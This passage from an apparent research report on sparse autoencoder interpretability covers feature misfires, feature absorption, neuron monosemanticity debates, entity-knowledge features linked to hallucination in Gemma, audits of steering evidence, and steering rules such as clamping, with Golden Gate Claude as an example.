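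Each component shrinks by λ/2, or to zero if it is smaller than that. A cue is one large component, so it loses λ/2 only once, while the varied part is spread over many small components that each shrink or vanish. For example, if λ is 0.5 and the cue and the varied part both have strength 1, the cue keeps 0.75 of its size. If the varied part has 16 dimensions, a typical component has size 1/√16 = 0.25, which equals λ/2, and about two-thirds of the components become zero. With 144 dimensions, a typical component has size 0.083, and nearly all become zero.

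Theorem 3.1 turns this into a bound on the energy, or sum of squares, that the code keeps from the varied part:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\Big] \le b^2\,\frac{2\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and *u* is the deduction divided by the typical size of a component. Since φ(*u*) shrinks as e^(−*u*²/2), and *u*² is proportional to the number of dimensions in the varied part, the bound falls exponentially as that number grows. The exact expected value under the same assumptions, shown in the last column of the table, is well below the bound.

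| Dimensions of the varied part | Typical component | *u* | Bound on energy kept | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 2 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 144 | 0.083 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

The cue keeps 0.75², or 56%, of its energy in every row. If researchers then look for features that separate texts about the concept from other texts, the cue's feature will stand out, even though it also fires when the cue word appears for another reason.

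A different penalty doesn't obviously help. The L0 penalty adds a fixed amount to the loss for each active feature, so keeping a component lowers the loss only when the component's square exceeds that amount. The cue then keeps its full size, but the small components still vanish. Ma and colleagues prove a similar theorem for Top-K SAEs, which keep the *k* largest activations at each token and set the others to zero.

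The theorem's weakest assumption is that the varied part spreads evenly over many directions, because real text is probably less even. A sentence about espresso may have one strong component for espresso, which would survive the penalty, and an SAE with tens of thousands of features could give it a feature of its own. The SAE would then learn separate features for espresso, lattes and cafés, and still have none for coffee in general. Ma and colleagues say that their model is simplified and describes an idealised coding step rather than all of SAE training. They use it to motivate experiments in which inserting a few words into ordinary text often activated supposed reasoning features. Those results are consistent with the theorem but don't show that its explanation is correct.

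### How a shared spelling leaks into a concept feature

In Theorem 3.1, the cue and the rest have separate features. A single feature can also combine the two, and whether it can be repaired then depends on their proportions. The following example uses made-up numbers to show how.

Suppose a model represents the spelling "coff" (**s**), coffee as a drink (**c**), funerals (**f**) and the spelling of "espresso" (**e**) as perpendicular unit vectors. Let the activation be 5**s** + 5**c** at "coffee", 5**s** + 5**f** at "coffin" and 5**c** + 5**e** at "espresso", so that "coffee" shares a spelling with "coffin" and a meaning with "espresso". Every feature below has a bias of −2.

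| Encoder direction | "coffee" | "coffin" | "espresso" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6**s** + 0.8**c** | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| **s** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **c** | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With the encoder 0.6**s** + 0.8**c**, "coffee" gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 5, and "coffin" gives 0.6 × 5 − 2 = 1, which is a leak. A threshold of 2 removes the leak and keeps "coffee", but it also removes "espresso", whose activation is only 2. A threshold of 1.5 would remove "coffin" and keep both drinks.

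With the encoder **s**, "coffee" and "coffin" both give 3, so no threshold can remove one and keep the other. This feature detects a string of letters and doesn't activate on "espresso". The two encoders behave much like features 18/9463 and 29/30028.

In general, an encoder α**s** + β**c**, where α weights the spelling and β the concept, gives 5α − 2 on "coffin" and 5β − 2 on "espresso". A threshold can let the feature fire on "espresso" but not on "coffin" only if β is larger than α. If α is larger, any threshold high enough to stop the feature firing on "coffin" also stops it firing on "espresso".

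An encoder along **c** alone would get all three words right, but training may not find it because the sparsity penalty favours combining properties that occur together. To rebuild "coffee" from separate features for spelling and meaning, the SAE needs activations of 5 and 5, for an L1 total of 10. A single feature whose decoder points halfway between **s** and **c** rebuilds the same vector with an activation of 7.07. As long as "coffee" is by far the most common word with this spelling, training favours the combined feature. If its encoder points the same way as its decoder, "coffin" and "espresso" both give about 1.5, so no threshold can separate them.

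The feature can misfire without superposition. The directions in the example are all at right angles, and the misfire comes from spelling that the two words share. Superposition would add some overlap, but if the directions for coffee and funerals had a dot product of 0.1, an encoder along **c** would pick up only 0.5 from "coffin", which the bias of −2 would easily cancel. The shared spelling contributes 3 before the bias in the first row of the table. At least with these numbers, similar words therefore cause larger leaks than accidental overlaps between unrelated concepts.

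### Feature absorption

The same saving can damage a second feature. In the example, the spelling "coff" is a broader category that includes every "coffee". Suppose the SAE has the combined feature for "coffee" and a general "coff" feature. If both fired on "coffee", the decoder would add the spelling twice. Training avoids this by turning the "coff" feature's encoder towards **s** − **c**. Before any bias, that encoder gives 5 on "coffin" and 0 on "coffee".

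The result is a feature for words containing "coff" that doesn't fire on "coffee", the most common of them. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the narrow feature has absorbed part of the broad one's role. It can happen wherever one category contains another. A feature for hot drinks might fire on cocoa and mulled wine but not on tea, because the tea feature already adds the hot-drink direction when it fires.

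Absorption mainly harms recall. Every excerpt for the hot-drinks feature fits the label, and nothing in the excerpts shows that tea is missing. Absorption also affects steering, since raising the tea feature also raises the hot-drink direction. Ma and colleagues distinguish absorption, which is a competition between nested features, from the loss described in their Theorem 3.1, which occurs even if the SAE has learned a perfect set of directions.

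Absorption might also explain why feature 29/30028 seems to miss the word "coffee" itself, although how the tokeniser splits words is a simpler explanation. A clearly negative dot product between the feature's encoder direction and the directions of the coffee features in the same layer would suggest absorption.

### What happens when too few or too many features are active

How much an SAE mixes things also depends on how many features can fire at once. Researchers choose this number before training in a Top-K SAE, but control it only indirectly, through the penalty weight λ, in an SAE with an L1 penalty.

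If the SAE may use too few features at once, a correct feature can do worse in training than one that mixes spelling with the concept. In another made-up example, let "coffee" be **s** + **c** and "espresso" just **c**, let the two words be equally common, and suppose that one feature must handle both because the SAE may use only one at a time. A feature along **c** reconstructs "espresso" perfectly but misses the spelling of "coffee", so its average squared error is 0.5. The best single direction is about 0.53**s** + 0.85**c**, which reconstructs neither word perfectly but has an average squared error of only 0.19.

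So training favors a coffee feature that includes a good deal of spelling, and this feature has a dot product of 0.53 with "coffin". If the SAE could use two features at once, one along **c** and one along **s**, it could rebuild both words without error, and the mixture would bring no advantage. A low limit on the number of active features makes each token's list of features short and easy to read, but each feature on the list can combine several things.

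If the sparsity constraint lets too many features be active at once, many different sets of directions can reconstruct the activations almost equally well, and the loss is barely lower for the set that matches separate concepts. Researchers can't find the right number from the reconstruction error alone, because the error falls as more features become active, whether or not the features improve.

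### Cammarata's claim that apparent mixtures have a common meaning

These explanations treat a feature that fires on unrelated things as a mixture that better training might separate. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that most such mixtures aren't arbitrary. Cammarata works at the AI start-up Goodfire and helped establish the view he now rejects. He writes about a model's own neurons rather than SAE features, but the two are closely connected because researchers turned to SAEs when neurons seemed to have several unrelated functions.

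The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape links them.

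Cammarata describes a process in language models called recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes another case in his newsletter, thezvi. A neuron in a frontier model fired mostly on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too.

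A neuron can have one main function that doesn't correspond to a human concept. In these examples, the inputs are linked partly or wholly by spelling. The first neuron began as a string detector and acquired a meaning later. If someone labelled it "home improvement", its activation on any other word containing "iy" would count as a misfire, even though the neuron's history explains it.

Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. (He appears to count a neuron's positive and negative directions separately.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

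Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in that model. Even this comparison doesn't measure a change in the neurons themselves, because the tools and the standard of judgement have changed since 2023.

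The percentages also depend on how many weak activations one counts, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations occurred where the next word was "boat", which his tool missed because it used only the preceding text. The usual labels for SAE features have the same weakness, especially in late layers.

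Some independent evidence suggests that looking at neurons is reasonable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described with about as few neurons as SAE features. This doesn't establish that each neuron has a single meaning.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports two of his reasons. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the example neurons still seem to him to have more than one. The first objection seems more important, because an ingenious person can find something in common between almost any two things. A V shape is convincing only if it predicts which new images will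 activate the neuron. The pool tables and the dobermann are evidence of that kind, but most of the neurons in the audit have no published test.

Nanda also doubts that understanding neurons one at a time gives a complete picture, because a neuron may do something different in combination with others. Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations is an open question, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. The same summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and Cammarata has promised a technical paper on language models to go with it.

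Even if he is right about neurons, superposition may still exist. An earlier Alignment Forum post makes this point in its title, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. A model could have neurons that each respond to one thing and still represent further concepts as combinations of neurons, using more directions than it has dimensions. A reader commented on the post that some directions may have one simple meaning that people don't recognise, just as someone who had never studied thermodynamics would struggle to recognise a direction for entropy. Such a feature would seem to misfire under any label a person was likely to write.

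The misfires Ronge and colleagues found fit Cammarata's account fairly well, because they mostly involve words with a shared spelling or a related sense. If features combined concepts arbitrarily, we would also expect a coffee feature to fire on words unlike "coffee" in both spelling and meaning. But a passage written to include the word "coffin" can't show how often the feature fires on words nobody thought to include.

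## Features that mark a name as known or unknown

Some features respond to whether the model knows anything about the person or thing a name refers to, which spelling alone can't reveal. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such features in Google's Gemma 2 models. If such a feature fires on the wrong name, the model might invent an answer (a hallucination) instead of saying that it doesn't know. Several researchers have proposed such misfires as one cause of hallucinations.

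### How Ferrando and colleagues selected the features

The researchers took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that this sorting is rough, because a model can guess a film's genre, or have learned a lot about a player but not the facts on the list.

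Next they ran the models with the Gemma Scope SAEs and recorded which features fired on the last token of each name. For each feature *j*, they compared how often it fired on known and unknown entities:

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

Here *f* is the share of entities on which the feature fires at all. A feature that fires on 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7. The score for unknown entities is the same difference with the sign reversed.

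To find more general features, the researchers scored each feature separately on players, films, cities and songs, and chose the one whose lowest score was highest. A feature that recognises only famous athletes would rank poorly because it would score near zero on songs. They also excluded any feature that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. The scores rose through the early layers and levelled off from about layer 9, and the most general features were in the middle of the model.

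The score can't separate names the model has facts about from names that just appeared often in its training data, because famous entities are usually both. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features fired more often on these titles and the known-entity features less often. But a new song is both unfamiliar and something the model has no facts about, so this test can't separate familiarity from knowledge either.

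### Michael Jordan and Michael Joordan

The best-scoring known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B fires on "Michael Jordan", and the best-scoring unknown-entity feature fires on "Michael Joordan". The same two features separate "12 Angry Men" from "20 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine" from "Turquoise Submarine".

"Joordan" is the weakest of the three examples because a feature that responded to misspellings would also pick it out. "20 Angry Men" contains no misspelling, and its last word is the same as in the real title, so the current token alone can't distinguish the two. The difference must come from "12" or "20", which attention carries forward to the end of the name. Ferrando and colleagues found that heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) in early layers do combine a name in this way. A detector for the whole string "12 Angry Men" could recognize that one film, but not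 thousands of players, songs and cities as well.

This is nearly the opposite of the "coff" feature, which fires on the same letters whatever they mean. It shows that a feature can respond differently to nearly identical strings when the difference matters for what the model does. But these are chosen examples, and the features are less accurate on average. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) measured them on 800 entities that were not used to select the features. In pairs of one known and one unknown entity, the known-entity feature was higher on the known one about 87% of the time, and the unknown-entity feature was higher on the unknown one about 75% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

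### Steering a model to decline or to invent

Ferrando and colleagues then tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which Google has trained to say when it lacks information. Declining to answer for this reason is called knowledge abstention, which differs from refusing a harmful request. They asked the model 100 questions about unknown entities and added the unknown-entity feature's direction to the residual stream, at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The model declined to answer almost every time. The same intervention even made it decline to say where the basketball player LeBron James was born.

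Adding the known-entity feature's direction reduced abstention only slightly overall. In one case, however, the unmodified model declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but after steering it described him as a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994.

*Do I Know This Entity?* also reports that two attention heads in later layers, which copy facts from a name to the end of the sentence, attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known names, so the feature might prevent the model from retrieving facts as well as lead it to decline. An earlier workshop version of the paper reports that features for specific entities, in earlier layers, contribute directly to the known- and unknown-entity features. If so, an error in an earlier feature could spread to them.

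Another feature shows how hard it can be to say what counts as a misfire. In Gemma 2B, an older chat model, Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that fire more strongly just before a wrong answer than before a right one. The best of them fires in ordinary text on phrases like "for reasons unknown" and "under investigation", so a label written from those texts would probably be "undisclosed information". The feature also fires when the model is about to give a wrong answer to a plain question about a song, although the question contains no such phrase. Under that label, this would count as a misfire, but firing in such cases is what makes the feature useful for predicting errors.

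### The default to decline in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. A circuit is a set of features that affect one another and together produce some behaviour. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, which quotes the researchers, this circuit makes the model decline questions by default, unless something inhibits it.

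When a question concerns something the model knows, a group of features fires and inhibits the model's default of declining to answer, so the model answers. In an Anthropic example reproduced in Maxim AI's *Tracing the Thoughts of Claude*, a question about Michael Jordan activates a "known answer" concept, which suppresses the default. A question about Michael Batkin, a person the researchers made up, doesn't activate this concept, so the model declines. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that when the researchers artificially added signals of familiarity to the question about Batkin, the model began to hallucinate.

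The same failure can happen without anyone interfering. If the model recognises a name but lacks the fact a user asks for, the known-entity features fire and switch off its default of declining to answer. The model then makes up a plausible answer.

In that case the features may not have misfired. If their label is "a name the model recognises", they fired correctly, and the fault is that recognising a name is enough to switch off the default. It would be a misfire if they fired on "Michael Batkin" because the model has seen many other Michaels. Both errors lead to the same kind of invented answer, but a more precise feature would fix only the second.

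Lindsey and colleagues took the features in this study from a cross-layer transcoder rather than an SAE. A cross-layer transcoder learns features that reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers (the layers that process each token separately) instead of rebuilding the residual stream. Theirs had 30 million features across all layers. They use it to build a simplified replacement for the model, trace how the features affect one another on a single prompt, and test the result by changing features in the real model. They say the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from the successes. The circuit is therefore good evidence that this mechanism can exist, but only weak evidence about how many hallucinations it explains.

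### Elon Ganor and Elon Musk

In an example from *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025), the prompt requires a model to identify Elon Ganor, who is much less famous than Elon Musk, but the model answers "Musk". The researchers call this error a reasoning shortcut hijack and attribute it to a strong association between Musk and the combination of "Elon" and "tech", which outweighs the full name. In another example, a model answers that a bass seen at a concert is a fish.

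The Ganor case resembles the misfires in this report because part of a name sets off the wrong concept, but it isn't evidence about SAE features. Bhatia and colleagues traced which parts of the model affect the answer, replaced internal states to see what changed, and linked the results to particular input tokens. They then drew a network of concepts with weighted links. They mention SAEs mainly as one of the rival methods they compare with their own. A known-entity feature might fire on "Elon Ganor" because of "Elon", but they didn't look for one.

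For broader evidence, they divide the strength of the correct links by the strength of all active links for each prompt, and find that models with a lower average ratio hallucinate more (a correlation of −0.863). This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because one would expect a wrong answer to come from a network dominated by wrong associations. They also say they haven't causally isolated the two competing pathways in their explanation.

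### Che and Li's audit of the two Gemma features

Ferrando and colleagues, like Anthropic, support their account by changing features and observing the output. Che and Li asked whether such experiments show that the model itself relies on the feature. They took the two best features from Gemma 2 2B, 13/7957 for known entities and 15/11898 for unknown ones, and tested them in the chat version of the model. They used a language model to classify whether each response was an abstention, and its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators.

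They first repeated the published steering with 15/11898, at the lower end of the range that Ferrando and colleagues had used. Abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities rose from 33.0% to 79.0%, an increase of 46.0 percentage points (95% interval 40.5 to 51.5). Ferrando and colleagues had counted abstentions by searching for stock phrases, a method that would count 92.3% of the same steered responses as abstentions. The effect is real and large, but part of the original near-total effect came from the counting method.

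Then they looked at how far the steering had moved the feature. On 400 new questions, its value before any threshold had a median of 4.8 and never went above 31.7. The published steering takes it to about 117.8, almost four times the highest value that occurred naturally. So they set the feature to fixed values at the last token of the name only:

| Value of 15/11898 | Abstention | Change |
|---|---|---|
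| Unedited | 37.0% | – |
| 15.5, near the top of its natural range | 38.5% | +1.5 points (−1.2 to 4.2) |
| 117.8, as in the published steering | 49.0% | +12.0 points |

Setting the feature to a value it often approaches by itself made almost no difference. Even the extreme value added only 12 points, compared with 46 for the published steering. The difference probably comes from the other tokens, because the published steering adds the direction at every position from the name to the end of the prompt.

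One test of the known-entity feature used pairs of names for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Using the common name instead of the rare one raised both the feature's value and the model's accuracy, which rose by 11.2 points (7.6 to 14.8) over 500 pairs. Keeping the rare name but copying in the whole residual stream vector from the common name raised accuracy by 10.6 points (7.2 to 14.0). Copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points (−2.0 to 1.6). The copied vector therefore contains information that helps the model answer, but this feature doesn't carry it.

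Edits this small, within the natural range, can change behaviour. To test this, Che and Li fitted a direction that separates prompts telling the model to refuse from prompts telling it to answer. Moving a prompt along this direction to the average value for refusals raised refusal by 29.0 points (18 to 39).

### Installation, removal and downstream rescue

The main tests use pairs of questions of the same type, one about a known entity (K) and the other about an unknown entity (U). Let *Y*(U, *z*_K) be the abstention rate on questions about unknown entities when the feature has the value it takes on the matched known entity, and likewise for the other combinations. The natural contrast is the difference in abstention rate without any editing, *Y*(U, *z*_U) − *Y*(K, *z*_K).

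Installation copies the unknown entity's feature value into the question about the known entity. It measures how much of the natural contrast the feature can produce on its own:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{Y(K, z_U) - Y(K, z_K)}{Y(U, z_U) - Y(K, z_K)}$$

Removal copies the known entity's value into the question about the unknown entity, and measures how much of the contrast disappears:

$$\rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{Y(U, z_U) - Y(U, z_K)}{Y(U, z_U) - Y(K, z_K)}$$

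Downstream rescue takes two edits. The first changes the model at an earlier point, so that both the feature and the behaviour change. The second puts the feature back to its natural value while the first edit stays in place. If *Y*_edit is the abstention rate after the first edit and *Y*_restored the rate after both, then

$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{Y_{\text{restored}} - Y_{\text{edit}}}{Y(U, z_U) - Y_{\text{edit}}}$$

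A result of 1 means the whole effect of the early edit passes through the feature, and 0 means none of it does. Che and Li use installation to measure sufficiency, and the larger of removal and rescue to measure how much the model uses the feature.

Gemma declined 45 of 148 questions about known entities and 86 of the 148 matched questions about unknown ones, a difference of 41. Installing the unknown-entity feature's values on the known-entity questions raised the number declined from 45 to 50, or 12% of that difference. Removing them on the unknown-entity questions lowered the number from 86 to 83, or 7%. The same interventions on the known-entity feature raised the 45 to 47 and lowered the 86 to 78.

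Che and Li also tested two things for comparison. One was the direction from the average activation for known entities to the average for unknown ones, which doesn't depend on an SAE. The other was a set of 147 SAE features that Pythia-70M uses to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The nurse is" and "The nurses are". They measured agreement by the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. The brackets give 95% intervals.

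| What Che and Li edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
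| 147 agreement features, decoder method | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |
| 147 agreement features, encoder method | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) | 0.98 (0.94 to 1.02) | 0.56 (0.47 to 0.65) |

The agreement features are an example of a good result. They show that SAE features can pass these tests, at least when taken together as a large set, in a tiny model, on a simple grammatical task.

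The Llama and Gemma directions give opposite results. In Llama, installing the direction's value nearly reproduces the behaviour, but removing it has little effect, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the value has a considerable effect, but installing it doesn't come close to reproducing the behaviour. This would be expected if the direction had to work together with something else.

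The last two rows differ only in how Che and Li wrote the new feature values into the model. The decoder method adds each feature's decoder direction in proportion to the intended change in its value. The encoder method searches for a change to the residual stream that makes the encoder output the new values almost exactly. It matches the feature values far better than the decoder method but reproduces the behaviour less well, because later layers take the residual stream as input, not the SAE encoder's output.

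### How much the audit can show

The fractions for the two Gemma entity features are small but uncertain. All four intervals include zero, and some extend above a third of the natural contrast. The audit's 148 pairs are enough to rule out that either feature alone accounts for most of the contrast, but not that it accounts for a sizable part. The paired questions also concern different entities, so they may differ in more than familiarity.

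The edits also affect only one token, and the size of an effect can depend on how widely an edit is applied. Setting Che and Li's own refusal direction to zero at one token in one layer lowered refusal by 5.0 points (1 to 10), while deleting it in every layer at every token lowered refusal by 45.0 points (35 to 55). Similarly, when Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity feature's direction, abstention fell sharply. The audit doesn't repeat this experiment, so the result remains some evidence that the model uses the direction. But it is hard to interpret, because deleting a direction everywhere also removes anything else the model represents along it.

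### Why a strong push is weak evidence

Each later part of the model reads the residual stream through its own weights, and many of these weights overlap slightly with any given feature's direction. Where the overlap is slight, a small change along that direction has little effect. Neurons that are already active pass the change on roughly in proportion, and neurons that are far from active barely respond. A very large change can switch on neurons that the feature hardly affects in normal use.

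The average value of feature 15/11898 differs by 4.59 between the known and unknown entities in the 148 pairs. Producing that difference takes about 16 units of the feature's decoder direction, whereas the published steering adds 400 units, roughly twice the length of the residual stream vector. For example, a later neuron might have input weights whose dot product with this direction is 0.05, and fire only when its input reaches 10. The natural difference would contribute 0.8 to that input, and the steering would contribute 20. The neuron would fire only under steering, and whatever it did to the output would look like an effect of the feature.

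Ferrando and colleagues' examples at different steering strengths fit this account. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. At coefficients of 200 and 300, it replied that it had no access to such information, which is the intended effect. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and from 800 to 1,000 it wrote about a soccer player called Leo Barnhart instead. Steering in this direction can therefore have several effects besides abstention.

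Steering shows that someone can control the behaviour through the feature, which may be all an engineer needs, but not that the feature controls the behaviour when nobody is steering. Misfires happen at natural activation values, so an experiment at four times the natural maximum is weak evidence of their effects.

### Do misfires cause hallucination?

Che and Li's removal test on the known-entity feature comes close to deliberately causing a misfire. When the model was given a name it didn't know, they set the feature to the value it has on a name the model did know. The model then answered thirteen questions it had previously declined and declined five it had previously answered, so abstention fell by 5.4 points, with an interval from 10.8 to 0. They didn't check whether the new answers were right, but the model had previously got every fact about these entities wrong, so most of the new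 answers were probably invented. On this evidence, a misfire of this one feature might lead to an invented answer about one time in twenty, though the interval also allows for almost no effect.

The broader direction has a clearer effect in Gemma. The same swap made the model answer 28 questions it had declined and decline three it had answered, a fall in abstention of 16.9 points (10.1 to 23.6). In Llama the fall was only 3.0 points (1.0 to 5.0). The claim that false familiarity with a name causes hallucination therefore has some support in Gemma, but only from a direction that combines many features.

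False familiarity also can't be assumed to explain most invented answers. Without any editing, Gemma answered 62 of the 148 questions about unknown entities. The known-entity feature may have been unusually high on those 62 names, or the model may not have learned to decline often enough. Comparing the feature's unedited values on names where Gemma answered and names where it declined would help distinguish these explanations.

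The audit doesn't refute Anthropic's circuit either, since that circuit involves groups of features in a different model. Groups may have effects that single features don't. Che and Li cite a 2026 study of a Qwen model by Caio Vicentino, in which steering a single feature didn't make the model better calibrated but deleting several features increased hallucination. But Lindsey and colleagues' evidence has the same weakness as other steering results if it depends on extreme values. In their paper's first worked example, they suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which a feature never reaches by itself. A test in Che and Li's style would copy the values that the known-entity features have for "Michael Jordan" into the question about Michael Batkin, and count how often the model stops declining to answer.

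## What steering does when a feature misfires

When someone steers a model, the effect of a misfire depends on the rule they use to change the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026), a paper on fluid simulation, lists three standard rules: adding, clamping and scaling. It describes them as common in work on language models too.

### Adding, clamping and scaling

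Adding moves the residual stream by a fixed multiple α of the feature's decoder direction **d**ᵢ:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Clamping sets the feature's activation *f*ᵢ(**x**) to a chosen value *c*. Researchers usually keep the part of **x** that the SAE fails to rebuild and replace only the feature's own contribution, *f*ᵢ(**x**)**d**ᵢ, with *c***d**ᵢ:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

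Scaling multiplies the present activation by a factor *s*:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (s - 1)\,f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Suppose a coffee feature fires at 4 on "coffee", misfires at 1 on "coffin" and stays at 0 on "table". The last three columns show how much of the decoder direction each rule adds.

| Token | Activation | Adding 8 | Clamping to 8 | Scaling by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "coffee" | 4 | +8 | +4 | +8 |
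| "coffin" | 1 | +8 | +7 | +2 |
| "table" | 0 | +8 | +8 | 0 |

Only scaling leaves "table" unchanged, because the feature is inactive there. Scaling amplifies the false activation on "coffin", but by less than the correct activation on "coffee". If the feature were a string detector that fired at 4 on both words, scaling would change both equally. Adding and clamping change "table" at least as much as "coffee", so their effect depends little on whether the feature had misfired on "coffin" before steering. With all three methods, attention can carry the change to later tokens.

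Clamping can also raise a feature on one token and lower it on another. If the feature's activation is 4 on "coffee" and 1 on "coffin", clamping it at 3 lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 2. For this reason, Duan (2026) steers by adding instead of clamping in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*.

Clamping a feature to zero, or equivalently scaling it by zero, suppresses it. This lowers the activation by 4 on "coffee", by 1 on "coffin" and by nothing on "table", so it removes both correct activations and misfires. Subtracting a fixed 4 also brings the activation on "coffee" to zero, but it lowers the activation on "table" to −4, a value the feature never has without steering. Ronge and colleagues used subtraction when "coffin" became "casket".

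Some researchers clamp a direction without an SAE. The method in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) removes the residual stream's component along one direction and adds a fixed amount of another direction. Because it has no encoder or threshold, it also removes components too small to make an SAE feature fire.

A fixed push and a removal can give different verdicts on the same feature, as *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) notes. For small edits, the change in the output is roughly the size of the edit times the output's sensitivity to it. Averaged over many prompts, that gives

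$$\text{average effect} \approx \text{average edit} \times \text{average sensitivity} + \text{covariance of the two}$$

A fixed push is the same size on every prompt, so the covariance between its size and the output's sensitivity is zero. Suppose a feature fires at 4 on one prompt, where the output moves by 0.5 per unit, and at 0 on another, where the output doesn't respond. Removing the feature changes the output by −2 and 0, or −1 on average. Subtracting 2 from the feature on both prompts is the same size of edit on average, but it changes the output by only −0.5 on average, which understates the feature's role. If the feature fired mainly where the output barely responds to it, as it might with some misfires, the fixed push would overstate its role.

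### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model's advice for spending $10 was to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and its love story was about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reports in his own *Golden Gate Claude* that when he asked the model to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

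The Golden Gate Bridge feature hadn't misfired, because nothing about $10 or pelicans would normally activate it. Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token of every input, which forces the concept into unrelated texts. Scaling the feature's activation instead would probably not have changed the answer about pelicans, because an activation of zero stays zero when multiplied. But it could have brought the bridge into an answer about another San Francisco landmark, since the feature fires weakly on those.

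Clamping a feature to a high value where its concept is absent gives some idea of what a very strong misfire would do. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on many kinds of programming error. When they clamped it to a large positive value on a program without a bug, the model made up an error message. When they clamped a feature for addition on code that adds nothing, the model treated the code as an addition.

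Natural misfires are much weaker than the activations used in steering. Templeton and colleagues typically had to set a feature outside its natural range to get an interesting result. They suspect this is because related features normally fire together, whereas they changed only one. They mostly stayed within ten times the feature's maximum in either direction. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

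### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

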